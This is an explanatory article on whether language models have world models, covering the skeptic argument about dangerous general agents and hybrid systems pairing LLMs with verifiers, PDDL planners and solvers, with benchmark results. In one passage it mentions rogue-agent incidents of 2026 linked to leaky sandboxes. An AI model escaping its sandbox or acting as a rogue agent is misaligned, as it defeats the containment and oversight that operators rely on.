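# Language Models Combined with External Planners, Simulators and Verifiers, and What They Mean for the Missing-World-Model Argument

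## What is a world model, and why do skeptics say language models lack one?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on trillions of words, mostly from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then tune it with sample answers and rewards for good output. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An agent is a system in which an LLM can also take actions, such as running commands, browsing websites or steering a robot. The system acts, receives the outcome as new input, and acts again.

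A world model is a representation that predicts how a situation will change if an agent takes a given action. For example, a teenager who learned to drive in summer and is now driving on snow for the first time knows that snow is slippery, predicts that braking hard will cause a skid, and slows down early. A version of this example appears in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which outlines proposals by LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. In this example, the present state is the car moving at speed on snow, the action is braking hard, and the predicted next state is a skid. A driver with such a model can compare several actions in imagination before taking one, which is planning in its simplest form.

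The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and so react more safely. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze would take shortcuts they had never walked, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers now also apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, according to Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Zhu distinguishes all of these from a policy, a rule that maps a situation directly to an action. For example, a driver who brakes at red lights out of habit is following a policy, which may work as well as foresight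 in familiar traffic but may not on snow.

### The skeptic argument

Some skeptics infer from missing world models that language models cannot become dangerous general agents. "General" here means capable across many kinds of task, and "dangerous" means competent enough to carry a harmful goal through. In steps:

1. Pursuing goals over many steps requires predicting the consequences of actions.
2. Language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions.
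3. Therefore language models will not become dangerous general agents.

The first premise has a mathematical defense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They treat the environment as a finite set of states in which an action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P, and they assume that the agent sees the current state in full. A goal may chain together up to n subgoals. The agent may be imperfect: for every such goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, so that δ = 0 means flawless performance and δ = 0.5 means succeeding at least half as often as possible. Someone who can only observe which action the agent picks for which goal can then compute an estimate P̂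 of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent goals it can meet by achieving either of two incompatible subgoals. The agent's choice reveals which one is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability. For an action that works half the time, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 if the agent is flawless on goals of up to 51 subgoals, and by at most 0.01 if it is flawless on goals of up to 5,001. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover nothing useful from agents that optimize only the next step, so a long horizon is essential. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

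The proof holds regardless of the agent's design or training, so it cannot settle whether language models lack a world model. If an LLM agent did reach long and varied goals, the proof implies that it would contain a world model, even if no one had set out to build one.

### The evidence about language models

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, describes a world model as a stable internal record of some set of things, which a system updates as those things change. An ant has one when it tracks its position while wandering and then walks straight home. A conventional chess program has one too, since it stores where each piece stands and updates that record after every move. Marcus argues that nobody can point to anything comparable inside an LLM, and that it has no place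 that holds everything about a given person and no procedure for revising that information. He says LLMs make things up because they reconstruct their answers from fragments of text. For example, one chatbot described the actor Harry Shearer as British, although Wikipedia correctly gives his birthplace as Los Angeles.

Marcus's main example is chess. An LLM can play the opening by imitation, because many recorded games begin with the same moves. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, so imitation no longer works and the LLM starts making illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but a reader sent him a game in which it had tried to make that move. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist Marcus consulted, got OpenAI's o3 to play illegal moves after as few as four moves.

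Those models date from mid-2025. *ChessBench* (July 2026) reports that frontier models still make illegal moves, and that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The paper's named author is Claude.ai, a chatbot, so these figures need independent confirmation. If they are right, most of the deficit disappeared once something else worked out the legal moves, but more than a quarter of the model's moves were still illegal even with the list.

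Researchers at Harvard and MIT ran a better-documented test on a generative model that gave turn-by-turn driving directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that the model had formed no accurate internal map of the city. When the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, the model's performance collapsed, according to Quanta Magazine. A system with a consistent street map could have routed around the closures. The magazine says such models instead learn "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that work case by case but do not form a coherent whole.

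Some evidence counts against the skeptics. Marcus accepts one result as solid, a 2023 study which found that a network trained on the board game Othello maintained a representation of the board. Zhu gives a general reason to expect more such results. Training text is full of descriptions of actions and their outcomes, so a model that learns to predict the text may also learn some of the dynamics, and training through interaction can strengthen what it learns. Marcus had already answered a similar suggestion in an earlier essay, *muddles about models*, where he argued that statistics that correlate with the world are no substitute for a structured representation that one can inspect and question. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a world model. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Marcus likens his own notion to a physics engine that tracks particular objects and their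 properties. He contrasts it with the thinner notion in a recent DeepMind paper, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. He suspects that such functions will not be enough for general intelligence.

LeCun's definition of a world model is simpler than Marcus's: "state, action, next state", as he said in an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). Marcus thinks LLMs lack a record of facts, while LeCun thinks they lack a procedure for imagining actions, predicting where each would lead, and searching for the sequence that ends in the desired state. An LLM on its own emits one token after another and does no such search. In slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026, in *World Models*), he distinguishes LLM-based agents, which map a state directly to an action and have "no way to imagine the effect of actions",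 from the agents he wants to build, which use a world model to predict effects before choosing an action.

He also doubts that text can teach a machine what it needs. A language has a finite vocabulary, so a network can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant anyway. LeCun's remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which turns its input into an abstract description without the unpredictable detail, then predicts the next description instead of the next image. In the 2022 outline, one module proposes action sequences, the world model predicts their results, a cost module scores the predictions, and the system carries out the first action of the sequence with the best score.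 LeCun's slides also compare the amount of data each learner receives. An LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibers each carrying about a byte per second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. These figures measure only raw volume, not how much of either stream is worth learning from.

LeCun has since left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, which had raised over a billion dollars by spring 2026 to build world models. If anything, his view of LLMs has hardened. He grants that AI now writes code and wins medals at the mathematical olympiad, but asks why it still cannot clear a dinner table. At Brown he called LLMs essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he did so again at a Paris summit in July. On 30 November,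 *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026) quoted him as saying that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

Neither Marcus's nor LeCun's argument leads directly to the reassuring conclusion in step 3. Marcus thinks that relying on systems without explicit models puts lives at risk. LeCun told his audience at Brown that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions and that acting in this way "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Both are describing machines that cause harm by mistake, whereas the skeptic argument is about machines that succeed at something harmful. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, reports Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but the reason he gives there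 is leaky sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain the agents), and he does not mention world models. The plainest example of inferring harmlessness from poor planning is a joke in Kambhampati (2024), *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved about 30% of them, and far fewer once he disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that does not affect ordinary planning software. He joked in a footnote that if GPT-4 ever went rogue, a simple planning problem would stop it.

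### The component reply

The argument moves from a fact about language models to a conclusion about agents, but an agent may contain what its language model lacks. This is the component reply. If the model cannot foresee what a plan will do, a separate program can compute the result and send bad plans back. Marcus points out that Stockfish, the leading chess program, divides the work in a comparable way, using a neural network to evaluate moves and conventional code to search through them. LeCun allows for hybrids too. He says systems that generate many candidates and have a second network pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", though he considers this a very primitive form of search. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts external representations as world models, and asks whether the language model and the software around it can together anticipate consequences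 well enough to guide action in unfamiliar tasks. LeCun might not accept every such part as a world model, since his slides list "world simulators" among the things a world model should not be.

In these systems, the language model is the *proposer*, which generates candidate plans, programs, proofs or actions. A *verifier* is a separate component that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. A *simulator* is a program that computes the results of a sequence of actions, and it often serves as the verifier. A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal, given a formal description of the available actions. This description is usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and lists the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. Such a description is itself a world model that people can read.

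A *false positive* is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a verifier is *sound* if it never accepts one. A search is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is sound, but a system that depends on it can't solve any problem. Kambhampati insists on verifiers outside the language model, in an arrangement he calls LLM-Modulo, because two studies from his group found that performance got worse when models checked their own answers, as the models accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones.

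A verifier is sound only relative to its specification, the formal statement of what it checks. In the example of the car on snow, suppose a program proposes to brake 30 meters before a junction, and a simulator computes whether the car will stop in time. If the simulator's equations describe dry asphalt, where 30 meters is enough, the verifier accepts the plan. That verdict is correct under the specification, but the car still slides into the junction. The same limit applies to a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean can establish that a theorem follows as stated, but a person still has to judge whether the statement captures what the mathematician had in mind.

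## How does a generate-and-test loop work?

In a generate-and-test loop, a language model proposes a candidate solution, a verifier checks it, and the model tries again until a candidate passes or the budget runs out. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out LLM-Modulo in detail as a framework for planning. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, then built and tested it. One of their test problems asked for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The loop runs as follows:

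1. The user states the problem. If the request is incomplete, a language model can help the user fill the gaps. A small program adds instructions, a list of available flights, hotels and restaurants, and an example of a finished answer.
2. The proposer writes a candidate, in this case an itinerary with transport, meals and a hotel for each day.
3. A format critic ("critic" is the framework's word for a verifier) checks that software can read the candidate. If not, the candidate goes straight back, since the other critics could not process it.
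4. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether the trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences. A language model may serve as a soft critic, but not as a hard one.
5. A controller merges the criticism into one new prompt, together with the original request and the rejected candidate. The first Myrtle Beach itinerary had two faults: the room had a minimum stay that the trip did not meet, and the breakfast on day 3 was not in the data. The new prompt listed both and asked for a corrected plan.
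6. The loop stops when every hard critic accepts a candidate, which then goes to the user. It also stops when the budget runs out, and then the user gets no plan. Gundawar and colleagues allowed ten rounds.

The only human input comes from experts, who help write the rules for each domain, and users, who clarify their requests. Nobody coaches the model between rounds, because a person who keeps pointing out flaws until a plan works may end up doing the planning.

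### A worked example

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in planning research. A hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) uses a PDDL version of the problem. In this version, the preconditions for picking up a block are that the block is clear (nothing is on top of it), that it is on the table, and that the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and those three facts are no longer true.

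Suppose C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The hard critic is VAL, a program that applies a plan's actions one by one, tracks the resulting state, and reports any action whose preconditions do not hold.

The first candidate goes straight for half of the goal: pick up A, stack A on B. VAL rejects it at once, because C is still on top of A:

> Invalid plan. Step 1 (pick up A) has an unmet precondition: A is clear.

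The second candidate clears A first, but then stacks A on B too early: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The first four actions are legal. At the fifth, A is sitting on B:

> Invalid plan. Step 5 (pick up B) has an unmet precondition: B is clear.

If the candidate had ended after four actions, every step would have been legal, and VAL would have reported an unmet goal instead: B is on C. The third candidate is correct:

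| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C; A and B are clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C; A is on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

The puzzle is small, but planning programs of the early 1970s that pursued one goal at a time failed on it. Such a program either puts A on B first and then has to undo that to move B, or puts B on C while C is still on A and then has to take the tower apart to reach A.

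VAL keeps a record of where each block is and contains the rules for updating it. Marcus cannot find such a record inside language models. In this loop, the language model only has to suggest sequences of actions, and a bad suggestion uses up one round.

The loop returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it, so the system is as sound as those critics, however poor the proposals are. Completeness depends on the proposer, because VAL can reject a plan but cannot write one. If the language model kept offering variants of the second candidate, the loop would run out of rounds even though a six-action solution exists. The user therefore can't tell from a failed run whether the problem has a solution.

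### The evidence for an outside verifier

The design grew out of experiments with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave it the rules of several planning domains and asked for plans. On average, about 12% of the plans worked. With one example in the prompt, the rate was 34% in Blocksworld, 4% in Blocksworld with disguised names (such as "attack" for "pickup"), and 14% in Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages. Of 50 people given an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

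The researchers then took 50 problems from each domain that GPT-4 had failed, and sent VAL's error messages back to it for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 82% of them in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, after an average of three to four rounds of feedback. With disguised names, it solved only 10%. These rates cover only problems that GPT-4 had already failed, although Kambhampati and colleagues later presented them as the loop's overall success rates. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical, the loop would solve the 34% of the full set that GPT-4 got right on its first try plus 82% of the rest, or about 88% in total.

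The loop can fail even when the verifier's messages are accurate, as a transcript from Valmeekam and colleagues shows. The problem used disguised names. GPT-4's sixth plan had eight actions. The last four would have solved the problem on their own, but the first four had put another block on top of the one the plan needed. The verifier, VAL, correctly identified the unmet condition. GPT-4 replied that the goal was impossible, and gave the same reply in every remaining round.

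Kambhampati's objection to models checking their own answers rests partly on a graph-coloring experiment in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). The task is to color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. Answers are easy to check by comparing the colors at the ends of each connection. On 100 small networks, GPT-4 alone got 16 right. When GPT-4 was also used to criticize each answer and ask for a better one, the score fell to 1. With a sound verifier in the same loop, the score rose to nearly 40.

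The main problem was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In 40 of the 100 cases, it produced a correct coloring at some point in the self-criticism loop but did not identify it as correct. In 39 of those, it reported clashes that did not exist and went on to a worse answer. The remaining case counted as a success only because the correct coloring came in the final round. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 100 correct colorings.

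Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, extended the comparison to other tasks, again with GPT-4 and 100 problems each. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The last two columns show results with a sound verifier that either only flags a wrong answer or also identifies its first error.

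| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier: "wrong" only | Verifier: first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% |

Self-criticism helped in ordinary Blocksworld, though less than a sound verifier did. In that domain, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of incorrect ones. When the names were disguised, it rejected 97% of correct plans.

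Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and having a sound verifier pick out a correct one. This is convincing for graph coloring, where 15 separate guesses with no feedback did as well as 15 rounds of detailed criticism. It fits the Blocksworld results poorly, since naming the first error gave 87%, compared with 60% for a bare rejection and 72% for 25 guesses without feedback. Gundawar and colleagues also found that explanations worked better than bare rejections when GPT-4o-mini scheduled meetings.

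Later work weakens the case against self-criticism. Bohnet and colleagues raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside verifier. With a perfect verifier in the same loop, the score was 91.5%. Their prompt gave the model the PDDL rules and told it to take each action in turn, check the preconditions, and write out the resulting state, which is essentially what VAL does. They also took a majority vote over five checks. Without the rules and these instructions, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 57.5% in a test with up to seven blocks. So a language model can predict the consequences of moving blocks fairly well if it has the rules and applies them one step at a time. It still isn't a sound verifier, and its most common error was still accepting wrong plans.

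The loop is still useful with better proposers. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. On its own, it solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems but only 23.6% of a harder set of problems that needed at least 20 steps. With a verifier in the loop, it solved 98.2% of the harder set.

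### Why a system that is never wrong can still fail

Gundawar and colleagues tested LLM-Modulo on four kinds of scheduling problem. In TravelPlanner, the model must produce a full itinerary that satisfies a budget and other constraints. In Trip Planning, it must find a route through three to ten cities with fixed lengths of stay. In Meeting Planning, it must plan a day to meet as many friends as possible, and in Calendar Scheduling, it must find a time when everyone is free. Each cell shows the success rate of the model alone, then the rate after up to ten rounds.

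| Model | TravelPlanner | Trip Planning | Meeting Planning | Calendar Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% → 15.0% | 6.2% → 12.1% | 32.8% → 51.9% | 36.9% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 56.1% → 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every model improved on every task, by between 6 and 37 percentage points. In TravelPlanner, however, even the best system failed about three quarters of the time. GPT-4o alone got 15 of the 180 itineraries right and 165 wrong. With the loop, it got 43 right and returned nothing for the other 137. Soundness guarantees only that the critics reject wrong answers. The language model still has to generate a valid itinerary, and fewer itineraries are valid when a request has more constraints. On the 200 trips with ten cities, the loop raised GPT-4o from 0 correct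 answers to 6, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0.

A wrong answer from an agent can do more harm than no answer. A travel assistant that books an impossible connection strands its user, while one that returns nothing only wastes some time. But returning nothing can also be harmful when there is little time to act, as with the driver approaching a junction on snow, who has to do something before the loop reaches its tenth round.

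Changing how the loop searches can recover some of the missing answers without any change to the critics. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for several candidates per round, its success rate on Calendar Scheduling rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. Removing hotels from later prompts once the critics had ruled them out raised GPT-4o's success rate on TravelPlanner from 21.1% in a baseline run to 36.1%.

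Correctness was also easier to guarantee here than it would be elsewhere, because the critics reused the benchmarks' own grading code. The guarantee still had at least one gap. The goal in Meeting Planning is to meet as many friends as possible, but its critic checked only that each meeting was feasible. A schedule with one feasible meeting would pass even if the user could have met five friends.

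### Checking the reasoning while the model writes it

LLM-Modulo checks a candidate only after it is finished. Reasoning models may write thousands of words before they answer, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent may also have changed a database or issued a refund by the time anyone checks its final answer. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), which Kambhampati co-authored, therefore checks the reasoning as the model produces it.

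In a maze problem, for example, the system lets the model write and, after every 40 paragraph breaks, starts a separate run of the same model on the text so far to list the moves made. Ordinary code checks those moves against the maze while the main run continues, so checking adds almost no delay when the reasoning is correct. If the code finds an illegal move, the system discards everything written since the check began, inserts an error message, and lets the model continue from there. After five corrections, it stops and outputs "No solution". Actions that would change something outside the model have to wait until the check is complete.

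Bhat and colleagues found that catching errors early gave higher accuracy than checking only final answers, using the same verifiers and up to four attempts. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 97.9% on mazes, and from 64.0% to 76.5% on writing verified code. However, the method adds a new source of error because the verifier relies on a language model to extract information from the reasoning. If the verifier receives the wrong moves, it can approve a bad path. Such extraction errors were rare in the mazes, affecting 0.04% of the extracted states.

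The method also depends on having the right rules. Bhat and colleagues had a language model turn written company policies into code that checks actions, and tested it on simulated customer service for a telecom company. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, completed 32% of the tasks alone and 42% with checks based on the policy. The researchers then studied some failed runs and added rules that the policy had left out, which raised the rate to 71%. One added rule required a data top-up to be exactly 2 GB, where the policy had said at most 2 GB. Checks drawn from each user's request raised the rate to 88%. Most of the improvement came from finding what the written policy had missed. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 55.0% to 57.7% on a harder benchmark. Where rules were vague, strict verifiers blocked some safe and useful actions.

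Other recent systems keep the basic loop but use verifiers that check more than one candidate or situation. *UPPAAi* (2026) pairs a language model with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing constraints. VAL follows a single plan from start to finish, whereas a model checker explores every way the modeled system could behave and returns a counterexample if any behavior breaks a requirement. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), the language model writes a program meant to solve every valid problem in a planning domain, along with a proof that it does so, and software checks the proof. The language model then needs to succeed only once per domain, because the resulting program can solve new problems without further guesses from the model.

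## When is it better to hand the search to a planner?

In a generate-and-test loop, the language model searches for an answer and a program checks it. In the other main division of labor, the language model translates the user's request into PDDL or logical constraints, and a planner or constraint solver does the search. This helps when a problem is easier for the model to describe formally than to solve. That was true of almost every planning problem researchers tried with the models of 2023 and 2024. The strongest models can now solve many such problems unaided, so the case for a planner rests more and more on its low cost and its guarantees.

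### What the language model has to write

PDDL splits a planning problem into two files. The domain file describes the available actions. For example, this action loads a package into a truck (adapted from an example in Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*):

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?t - truck ?place - location ?p - package)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?place)
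                     (at ?p ?place)
                     (>= (capacity ?t) (weight ?p)))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t)
               (not (at ?p ?place))
               (decrease (capacity ?t) (weight ?p))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for particular trucks, places and packages. The preconditions are that the truck and the package are in the same place and that the truck has enough spare capacity. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at that place, and the truck's spare capacity has fallen by the package's weight.

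The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. For example, a truck and a package might start at the depot, and the goal might be to have the package at the office. Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false.

A typical planner begins at the starting state, tries every action whose preconditions hold, and computes the resulting states. It then continues from the state that an estimate, called a heuristic, ranks closest to the goal. It also keeps a list of visited states, so if the number of states is finite, it must eventually reach the goal or run out of states to try. Given enough time and memory, this search is both sound and complete, whereas LLM-Modulo is only sound.

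Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, tested this arrangement with GPT-4 and a planner called Fast Downward. They assumed that a human expert had written the domain file, so GPT-4 only had to write the problem file. They also showed it one example problem in English with its PDDL version. Without the example, the system solved no tasks in any of the seven domains. When GPT-4 translated a five-block problem this way, it used a made-up fact called "empty" and left out that the bottom block was on the table. The table shows how many of the 20 tasks in each domain ended in a valid plan when GPT-4 had an example.

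| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting patterns on a floor) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building structures from blocks) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tires) | 15% | 90% |

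A planner can also look for the best plan. Liu and colleagues asked a household robot to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4 alone had the robot deliver the bottle and then come back for the can, for a total score of 31, where lower is better. The planner found a route that dealt with the can on the way, for a score of 22. But finding the best plan takes longer than finding any plan that works. In Barman, the planner found the best plan within 200 seconds for only 20% of the tasks.

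### Travel planning with a constraint solver

Travel planning suits a constraint solver better than a planner, because meeting many requirements at once matters more than the order of actions. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used language models to translate requests for such a solver. The requests came from TravelPlanner, the benchmark on which LLM-Modulo failed about three quarters of the time.

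The language model first lists the steps needed to formalize a request, then turns each step into code. Suppose the user wants to visit two cities in five days, which takes three journeys. If the days run from 0 to 4 and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the days of the journeys, the constraints on the dates are:

d₁ = 0,  d₃ = 4,  0 < d₂ < 4

Further constraints cover matters such as the budget and the type of room. The code passes them all to a solver called Z3, which either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist. Hao and colleagues report these success rates on TravelPlanner:

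| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.4% |
| o1-preview alone | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo with GPT-4-Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo with o1-preview | 65% |
| Mistral Large with Z3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.3% |

On a larger set of 1,000 requests, Claude 3 Opus with Z3 reached 93.9%. The solver usually took less than a minute per request, and only 1.3% of requests hit the 30-minute limit.

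People had done part of the work in advance by writing steps and code for three sample requests in the prompts, which covered almost every kind of constraint in the benchmark. But the method also carried over to four other tasks, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. With one travel example and a few lines of description, GPT-4o and the solver found the best solution to these tasks in 72% to 100% of cases.

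The solver can also prove that a request is impossible, whereas a generate-and-test loop runs out of rounds. Z3 then identifies a set of conflicting constraints, and the language model can suggest a change. In one case, there was no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, so the language model looked up the available destinations and proposed another city. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips. Some simulated users refused to give up one thing, such as their budget, while others agreed to every suggestion. The system found a feasible trip within ten rounds 79% of the time on average, compared with 25% without the solver.

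### A correct solution to the wrong problem

The planner's guarantee covers only the problem it receives. Suppose a truck can carry 5 more kilograms and the package weighs 7, but the language model writes the remaining capacity as 50. The planner would find a plan that includes loading the package. VAL would accept the plan because it checks against the same files, and the driver would have an overloaded truck.

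LLM-Modulo is less exposed to this problem because experts help write its critics, which check proposals against rules that did not come from the proposer. In a translation system, the language model writes part of the specification, and nothing independent checks that part.

Some translation errors are easy to notice because they make the problem unsolvable. Most of LLM+P's failures were of this kind. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected. Missing facts count as false, so the robots could not cross the floor and the planner found no plan. Errors that leave the problem solvable are harder to notice. On the 1,000 travel requests, Claude 3 Opus with Z3 delivered 954 itineraries, of which 939 met all the requirements. The other 15 presumably satisfied the constraints the language model had written, but not those the user had set.

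The clearest evidence comes from *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simplified version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with one box, drawn in text characters, so the only solution is to keep walking in the same direction. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B) still failed increasingly often once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute these failures to miscounting. If a model has a small chance p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length ℓ right is about (1 − p)^ℓ. With p = 2%, that chance is about 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100.

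They then gave GPT-5-mini a domain file written by people, a planner, and three attempts per puzzle. Accuracy fell more slowly as the corridors got longer, but the overall gain was modest. Only seven of 320 runs produced PDDL with syntax errors. Most failures came from valid PDDL that described the wrong corridor, often one that was too short, so the planner's solution stopped before the box reached its goal. The planner took over the search, but a straight corridor requires hardly any. GPT-5-mini still had to read the map itself, which was the difficult part for it.

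### Can frontier models do without a planner?

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with the best planning software. The study has since been updated with models from 2026. It used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were far larger than those in earlier tests of language models. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a widely used benchmark. Each language model received the full PDDL files, had one attempt per task, and could not use tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. VAL checked every plan.

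Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best planner and the winner of one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a planner that researchers often use as a baseline, solved 204. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better than these earlier models because OpenAI trained it on problems that require reasoning.

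The test was repeated with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 dropped to 152.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, names disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
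| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools for a repair) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

These results overturn the claim that language models cannot plan. When Kambhampati and colleagues made that claim in 2024, they could point to GPT-4's near-total failure on Blocksworld with disguised names. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved 31 of 45 much larger problems of the same kind. Memorized puzzles explain little of its score. In its written reasoning, it often recognized four of the disguised domains, such as Sokoban, from their structure, but it never recognized the other four. Disguising the names lowered its score by seven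 tasks in each group of four.

However, every task came with PDDL files that stated exactly what each action required and what it would change, along with every relevant fact about the starting state. The results therefore show that a language model can use a written world model to find long plans, sometimes of more than 200 steps, but not that it could predict the effects of actions nobody had described. Gemini also didn't have to count characters in a drawing, the step at which GPT-5-mini failed in the corridors, because the files listed the layout as explicit facts.

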